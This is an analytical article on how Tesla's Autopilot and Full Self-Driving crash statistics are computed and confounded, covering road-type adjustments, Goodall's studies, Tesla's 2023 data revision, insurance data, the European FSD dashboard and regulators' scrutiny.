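Noah Goodall, a traffic safety researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, did most of the detailed statistical work on the quarterly reports. He was a guest on Niedermeyer's podcast, Autonocast, in August 2024, and the notes for the episode, *Noah Goodall on Measuring ADAS Safety*, credit him with "some of the only peer-reviewed work" on Tesla's safety claims. Niedermeyer had objected in 2016, without giving numbers, that Tesla was comparing different kinds of roads, and Goodall supplied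 the numbers.

### How road type can create a safety advantage

Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, so a Tesla crashes once per 3 million miles on highways and once per 500,000 miles in cities with or without it. Suppose also that drivers do 90 percent of their Autopilot miles on highways, but only 30 percent of their manual miles.

Consider a hypothetical in which Teslas crash once every 3 million highway miles and once every 500,000 city miles, with or without Autopilot. Over 10 million Autopilot miles, 9 million on highways and 1 million in cities, there would be 3 highway crashes and 2 city crashes, for a total of 5. Over 10 million manual miles, 3 million on highways and 7 million in cities, there would be 1 highway crash and 14 city crashes, for a total of 15. Autopilot would average 2 million miles per crash and manual driving about 667,000, so Autopilot would look three times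 as safe even though it had prevented no crashes.

In this example a city mile is six times as risky as a highway mile, but the real gap is probably smaller. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman calculates that crashes are 2.97 times as frequent off highways, using a baseline that Tesla published with its separate Full Self-Driving figures. At that ratio, the same road mix makes Autopilot look about twice as safe. Even if every Autopilot mile were on a highway and every manual mile in a city, the difference in roads could make Autopilot look at most 2.97 times as safe. Road type could therefore account for all of the 1.7-fold advantage in Tesla's 2018 figures, but not all of the 6.4-fold advantage in its 2025 figures.

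Changes in the mix of roads can also distort comparisons over time. Electrek's *Tesla’s Autopilot safety data is getting worse* argued that the reports were useful only for comparing Autopilot with its own past. By that measure, results had worsened year over year for three straight quarters through the third quarter of 2025, and Tesla had lowered its claim from 10 times safer than human drivers to 9 times. Electrek concluded that Autopilot was getting worse. It may have been, but if the highway share in the example falls from 90 to 80 percent, Autopilot drops from 2 million miles per crash to 1.5 million with no change in the software.

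### Goodall's adjustment for roads and age

Goodall (2023) made this correction with real data in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, using Tesla's figures for the eleven quarters from July 2018 to March 2021. By then Tesla was dividing manual driving into miles with its active safety features on and miles with them off, and Goodall compared Autopilot with the miles driven with them on.

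Goodall used a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, to estimate where people used Autopilot. The cars had covered 323,384 miles, and 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 percent of other miles. He estimated the risk on each kind of road from a study that had recorded 3,500 US drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After he weighted those drivers by age to match the country, they had 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, a ratio of 2.01.

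He then asked what Tesla's crash rates would have been if both groups had driven 28 percent of their miles on freeways, as the recorded drivers had. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported the equivalent of 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. If f is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, then 0.93f + 0.07(2.01f) = 23.9, so f is 22.3. With 28 percent of miles on freeways, Autopilot's overall rate is 0.28f + 0.72(2.01f), or 38.6. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual miles already had nearly that mix of roads.

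Over all eleven quarters, Autopilot's crash rate was 43 percent lower than the manual rate before the adjustment and 10 percent lower after it. Brad Templeton had made a similar correction in Forbes in 2020, using death rates by road type, and it also substantially reduced Autopilot's advantage.

Autopilot's adjusted rate was 10 percent lower on average, but the gap grew over time. In Goodall's quarterly figures, it was only about 2 percent through the end of 2019 and 19 percent from 2020 on. The software may have improved, but the pandemic may also have changed who was driving and where, and Tesla's totals can't be used to separate the two effects.

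Goodall adjusted Tesla's crash rates for drivers' ages. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, under 1 percent were younger than 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers, and drivers in that age group have the highest crash rate. Giving Teslas the same age mix as the country's drivers raised their crash rates by about 11 percent. He applied the same correction to Autopilot and manual driving, so it affects the comparison with other American drivers but not the comparison between the two modes.

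Goodall lists five assumptions that could be wrong. The road-use data came mostly from around Boston, in or before early 2018, and some roads with a 55 mph limit aren't freeways. He assumed that Teslas have the same ratio of freeway to non-freeway risk as other cars and meet the same conditions on a given type of road. The last assumption, that his crash definition matches Tesla's, is the most worrying. The following check, which Goodall did not publish, repeats his adjustment with different estimates of how much riskier other roads are than freeways.

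| Risk off freeways relative to freeways | Source of the ratio | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Airbag crashes in the study of 3,500 drivers | 47% lower |
| 2.01 | Severe and police-reportable crashes, as Goodall used | 10% lower |
| 2.97 | Tesla's later baseline | 18% higher |

The first row uses something close to Tesla's own definition of a crash, but it is based on only about nine crashes, too few to compare two kinds of road. The last row depends on a baseline that Koopman himself distrusts. So Goodall's 10 percent is one reasonable estimate among several, and it could be wrong in either direction. His paper shows that road type can plausibly explain most or all of the advantage Tesla reported in those years.

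Other differences remain uncorrected. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, which are riskier moments, and that some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow.

### The January 2023 revision

Starting with the second quarter of 2021, Tesla no longer published separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features. Between January 5 and 8, 2023, it revised all its past reports to use only two categories, "using Autopilot technology" and "not using Autopilot technology". The old numbers were no longer on its website, but the Internet Archive had copies, and *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the two versions.

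Tesla said it had found events in which no restraint deployed, events it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. Its corrections lowered the Autopilot rates by 3.6 percent on average and changed the manual rates much more.

The revision changed the Autopilot rate for the first quarter of 2021 from 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles to 21.6. It also replaced the two manual rates, 48.8 with active safety features and 102.2 without them, with a single rate of 101.6. Before the revision, the rate for ordinary manual driving in a Tesla, with emergency braking on, was about 2 times the Autopilot rate. The only manual rate available afterward was 4.7 times the Autopilot rate.

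If Tesla had merged the two manual groups, the new rate would be their average, weighted by miles. To get 101.6 from 48.8 and 102.2, about 99 percent of manual miles would have to be driven without active safety features, which is very unlikely. Teslas turn automatic emergency braking back on at the start of every drive, and a survey of several makes of car at service departments found 93 percent of front crash prevention systems switched on. If 93 percent of manual miles had the features on, the merged rate would be about 53 and Autopilot's advantage about 2.4 times.

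In seven of the eleven quarters, the merged rate is higher than both of the old ones, so it can't be an average of them. Tesla must also have changed the underlying crash or mileage figures. Goodall therefore did his main calculation for the second quarter of 2020, when the merged rate fell between the old ones. Even in that quarter, for averaging to produce the merged rate, Teslas would have had to drive about 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them.

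Goodall considered three explanations:

- Tesla may have counted a mile as "with" active safety features only if every feature was working. He thought this unlikely, because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40, so no mile would ever have qualified.
- Tesla may have used some other threshold, such as a minimum number of features, or older cars may have lacked features that newer ones had.
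- Tesla may have left data out. In 2021 it had described the manual category as "no Autosteer and active safety features", which could mean that cars using those features weren't in it.

He also noticed that the rate without active safety features varied more from quarter to quarter than the rate with them, as one would expect if it were based on fewer miles. (His text swaps the two labels, but his table is clear.) The variation is weak evidence of fewer miles, since the cars and their software were changing too.

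Goodall asked for clarification and did not accuse Tesla of manipulation. The Autopian's *Is Tesla Miscounting Crashes To Make Autopilot Seem Safer?* also left open whether the change was deliberate. The change may have an innocent explanation. If the old category "with active safety features" covered a small and unusually safe share of manual driving, the revised rate is the better one and Goodall's earlier study used the wrong comparison. Applying his road adjustment to the revised figures for the same eleven quarters makes Autopilot's crash rate 40 percent lower than that of manual driving, instead of 10 percent. Tesla could resolve the question by publishing the miles in each category.

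Electrek (2025) says that Tesla stopped reporting for over a year and edited its earlier data when it resumed in 2024. Goodall dates the large revision to January 2023, before the gap, so Electrek either described a second edit or misdated the first.

### Tesla's defense

Tesla gave its fullest defense of the data during that pause, in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, which it posted on X in December 2023 in reply to a Washington Post article. Its latest quarterly figures at the time, for the fourth quarter of 2022, were one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.40 million without. Tesla added that recent data showed Autopilot was about 10 times safer than the US average and about 5 times safer than a Tesla with no Autopilot technology enabled. It promised more detail "in the near future".

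Tesla was right that accounts of individual crashes, many of them from plaintiffs' lawyers, can't replace a rate based on billions of miles. Tesla also compared Teslas with other Teslas, which answers most of the objection about vehicle age, and the comparison covered enough miles that chance was no longer a serious problem.

But the post gave no crash rates by road type, even though Tesla wrote in it that Autopilot, properly used, "provides safety benefits on all road classes". Tesla also argued that customers are far safer because they can decide when Autopilot is appropriate. This choice may be good for safety, but it also biases the comparison, as Palko had pointed out about Tesla's first figures.

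### Insurance claims

Insurance data offer a check that doesn't depend on Tesla's crash records. The result most favorable to Tesla came in 2018, when the Highway Loss Data Institute, the insurance-data affiliate of IIHS, found 13 percent fewer collision claims. That August, IIHS still urged caution about automation in *Reality check* (2018), citing research and deadly crashes.

The 13 percent fall in claims is not directly comparable to Tesla's ratios, because claims cover all of a car's driving, including the miles with Autopilot off. As with NHTSA's 40 percent, Autopilot is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If drivers used it for a fifth of their miles, Goodall's figures for road use and risk imply that those miles would produce only about 14 percent of crashes without it. To cut claims by 13 percent on its own, Autopilot would have to prevent nearly all of those crashes.

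More recent insurance results don't favor Tesla, though they are weak evidence about Autopilot. Koopman, in *Debunking Tesla "Safest Car On The Road" claims*, notes that Tesla isn't in the top ten in any category of the IIHS insurance ratings. When he compared insurance outcomes a few years ago, a new Tesla did about as well as his own Volvo, which was more than ten years old. He warns that insurance outcomes also depend on who was to blame. They also reflect the whole car. Even a perfect Autopilot could prevent only a modest share of crashes, so a Tesla could rank poorly even if Autopilot helped. The IIHS data on Nissans, which showed no added benefit from lane centering, come closer to isolating the effect of steering assistance, although Nissan's system differs from Tesla's.

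## Tesla's Full Self-Driving safety figures since November 2025

In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate safety figures for FSD. It claimed that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, and its website still made that claim in May 2026. This time Tesla explained its method in writing, reported highways and other roads separately, and compared FSD with manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. Niedermeyer had complained since 2016 that Tesla compared different kinds of cars on different kinds of roads, and these changes partly address his complaint.

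### The sevenfold claim

On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the average US vehicle. Koopman pointed out that the 5 million figure is the one to use when judging whether FSD makes a Tesla safer. Teslas using FSD went 1.8 times as far per major collision as those manually driven Teslas, and 5.9 times as far as the average US vehicle.

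Koopman did not trust the 1.8 figure either. People who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers, and they can choose to use it on easier miles. Sun glare, for instance, reportedly makes the system switch off, and glare is dangerous for human drivers too. He concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

The US average also has problems. Tesla divided the miles traveled by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in a federal estimate of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. That source has no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla split the national rate in the same proportions as the crash rates of its own manually driven cars. The 2.97 ratio Koopman calculated from this baseline therefore applies to Teslas rather than to US traffic in general.

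Tesla counts its own major collisions differently, by whether an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and many cars that need towing have airbags that did not deploy. In May 2026, Reuters investigated this mismatch in Tesla's earlier claim of a tenfold advantage. Tesla's finance chief had used the claim to promote FSD in July 2025, although the figure mixed FSD with Autopilot. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell to about threefold. Two other researchers checked his calculation. His result is better than the rough 1.6 that comes from treating Tesla's benchmark as all police-reported crashes.

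If the same correction applies to the sevenfold claim, the figure falls to a little over twofold. The adjusted figure still compares Teslas averaging 4.1 years old with a national fleet averaging 12.8 years, and many of the older cars lack automatic emergency braking.

Tesla says it chose the towing data because they came closest to its own definition of a major collision. But the same federal data include whether airbags deployed, so a closer match was available. Tesla also repeats its point that some crashes are missing from police records, but that matters less for crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag.

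Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the US. Like Musk's 2016 figure of half a million lives, this estimate assumes that the ratio is real and applies to everyone. Researchers told Reuters that saving that many lives would require replacing every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, with a Tesla on FSD.

### The European dashboard

The best evidence for FSD is in Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard the company prepared for European regulators. Tesla needs exemptions from Europe's rules on driver assistance, partly because FSD starts maneuvers itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

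The dashboard gives crash counts and mileage for North America from January to October 2025. Tesla counts both major and minor collisions. Minor collisions change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without deploying an airbag or similar restraint. The table compares major collisions in Teslas running FSD on the Hardware 4 computer with those in manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

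| Road | FSD miles | FSD crashes | FSD crashes per million miles | Manual crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 million | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 201 million | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collectors | 423 million | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local roads | 82 million | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

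Chance can't explain any of these differences. Minor collisions were also 48 to 59 percent less frequent with FSD.

Across all roads, Teslas on FSD went 2.5 times as far per major collision as manually driven ones. Part of that difference comes from road type, because 63 percent of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent of manual miles. At the table's manual collision rate for each road type, FSD's mileage would have produced about 257 major collisions on highways, 92 on arterials, 321 on urban collectors and 82 on local roads, or 752 in all. Tesla counted 382, so adjusting for road type reduces FSD's advantage to about 2.0 times.

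Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, made much the same claim in July 2026. He said FSD went twice as many miles between collisions as manual driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. This is far less than seven or ten times, but it would still be a large benefit if FSD caused it. The road differences Niedermeyer pointed to could account for most or all of Autopilot's early advantage, but they account for only a modest part of this one.

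Niedermeyer's objection that Tesla compares unlike cars and drivers still partly applies, because the manual group includes older Teslas without Hardware 4 and owners who never bought FSD. Tesla acknowledges on the dashboard that it did not control for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the driving, and that its results are "not […] causal estimates from a randomized experiment". On its public safety page, it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

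Tesla made a better-matched comparison for lane changes, using only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, it counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million FSD lane changes and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a rate 99 percent lower with FSD. But minor highway collisions overall were only 52 percent less frequent with FSD. The gap suggests that people make many of the harder lane changes themselves, such as a swerve to avoid a stopped car. Tesla didn't publish overall crash rates for this group of cars.

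The dashboard also makes Tesla's quarterly Vehicle Safety Reports harder to believe. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla's quarterly report gave one crash per 993,000 miles of manual driving, while the dashboard's counts, under what looks like the same definition, give one per 2.05 million. Since the first quarter, miles per crash had fallen by a third in the quarterly reports but risen from 1.85 million on the dashboard. The two sources may cover different regions or cars, but Tesla does not explain the difference. If the dashboard is right, Autopilot's advantage over manual driving that quarter was about threefold rather than 6.4-fold.

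### Results from European roads

The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, and four other countries followed by June. Tesla then added crash data from about 70,000 European users, summarized in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). By August 24, these users had driven 102 million kilometers on FSD and had 12 collisions. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 627 collisions in 1.3 billion kilometers. Tesla's headline figure was 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD.

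That ratio pools highways with other roads. Adjusting for road type as above lowers it to 3.4, and with only 12 collisions, the 95 percent range runs from about 1.9 to 6.5. The European data therefore support an advantage but leave its size very uncertain. In July, Tesla had put the ratio at 5.2, based on 65 million kilometers of driving.

Driving by Tesla's own test drivers provides almost no further evidence about FSD's safety. They covered about a million miles in Europe with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD. Manually driven Teslas in Europe would average 1.2 major and minor collisions combined over that distance, with a 31 percent chance of having none.

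### Crashes missing from the count

Tesla applies the same five-second rule to FSD as to Autopilot, while NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Koopman and Reuters object to the shorter window. If FSD makes a mistake and the driver takes over but crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash. But a car at 60 mph travels half a mile in 30 seconds, so the longer window would also include crashes that had nothing to do with FSD.

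Tesla's count can still miss crashes that destroy a car's transmitter. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Missing these crashes favors Tesla in a comparison with national figures, because police count crashes whether or not the car can transmit data. It has less effect on the comparison with manually driven Teslas, because their transmitters can be destroyed too.

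FSD's road-adjusted advantage in North America would disappear if Tesla had missed about 370 FSD crashes, almost as many as it counted. That seems too many for these problems to explain, but a smaller number would still shrink the advantage.

### Who can check the figures

In the US, hardly anyone outside Tesla can check its Full Self-Driving safety figures. Crash reports under the Standing General Order still don't include mileage, and Tesla redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained about both in a letter to NHTSA that Markey's office (2026) published on June 16. They wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details.

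The letter's criticisms of Tesla's statistics come from Reuters and Koopman, so they are not independent support. The part about NHTSA is more useful. The senators asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the data behind them, and why it allowed the redactions. They also wanted it to collect data on mileage, road type and operating conditions. NHTSA had recently described the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. That purpose is reasonable, but it leaves nobody checking the comparisons that companies publish.

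The senators asked for answers by July 6, and it is unclear whether NHTSA gave any. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims earlier, in May, NHTSA referred the news agency to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

Tesla says it froze its data in October 2025 for a months-long audit with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The audit covered whether Tesla had assigned crashes to the right driving mode, removed duplicates and matched the crashes to vehicle records. According to Alvarez, the RDW also reviewed 1.8 million kilometers of data and more than 1,000 test runs. Tesla's quarterly reports don't seem to have had similar scrutiny. But an audit of the counts can't show whether FSD and manual drivers faced the same conditions.

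The RDW concluded that FSD, used correctly, makes "a positive contribution to road safety". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit in Brussels, objected in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supported this. ETSC had formally asked the RDW for the evidence, according to its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Tesla has since put much more data online, but in totals that outsiders can't trace to individual crashes.

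Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that Tesla had also presented the disputed statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. A Swedish official said that regulators "look beyond headline figures", according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). ETSC's spokesperson wanted Tesla to give the data to a university to verify.

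A decision on EU-wide approval is still pending. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the European Commission had moved a meeting on it to December 15. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, is possible then.

### Niedermeyer on supervision

Niedermeyer seems to have said little in public about the FSD statistics themselves. His most relevant argument is still the one he gave Current Affairs in 2022, that anyone supervising automation eventually stops paying attention, regardless of skill or good character. Better data on roads or cars would not answer that argument. He called supervision a "vigilance task", fundamentally different from driving. The supervisor has almost nothing to do, and moments that need a response become rarer as the software improves. When one comes, the person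 must immediately grasp the whole traffic situation and handle the car well.

He also cited a study in which two groups used the same system under different names. The people who were told it was essentially self-driving used it less safely.

If he is right, FSD's crash rate depends on how well drivers supervise as well as on how well the software drives. FSD's overall rate on the dashboard is 0.2 major collisions per million miles. Ignoring crashes that other people cause, that rate could come from software that would crash 20 times per million miles on its own, with drivers preventing 99 percent of the crashes, or from software that would crash twice, with drivers preventing 90 percent. If drivers then failed to prevent one more of every hundred potential crashes, the rate would double with the worse software and rise by only 10 percent with the better.

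Tesla agrees that the low collision rates on its dashboard reflect FSD and the driver together, including the driver's ability to take over. It disputes the claim about attention, and reports that its cameras detected a third as many signs of fatigue per highway mile with FSD as in manual driving. In another test, more than 90 percent of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before an FSD lane change. But those were Tesla's test drivers in Europe, and Niedermeyer had warned against treating customers like trained safety operators. Tesla says a separate test with untrained drivers gave consistent results.

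Between 2024 and 2025, FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold, while major collisions per mile fell by 40 to 43 percent on each type of road other than highways. The highway rate rose by 17 percent, which could easily be chance. In 2022 Niedermeyer said FSD was so "janky" that nobody could trust it, which he thought was the only reason it hadn't yet crashed. The software has improved since then, so his argument might lead one to expect a higher crash rate. Drivers may still have become less attentive, but if so, better software more than offset this on roads other than highways.

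Tesla's safety statistics came from drivers whom it required to pay attention, so they measure driver and software together. That combined rate is the right one for an owner who will keep watching the road, but it can't show that watching is unnecessary. Musk nevertheless told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while FSD drove, and that it would decide after looking at "the safety statistics".
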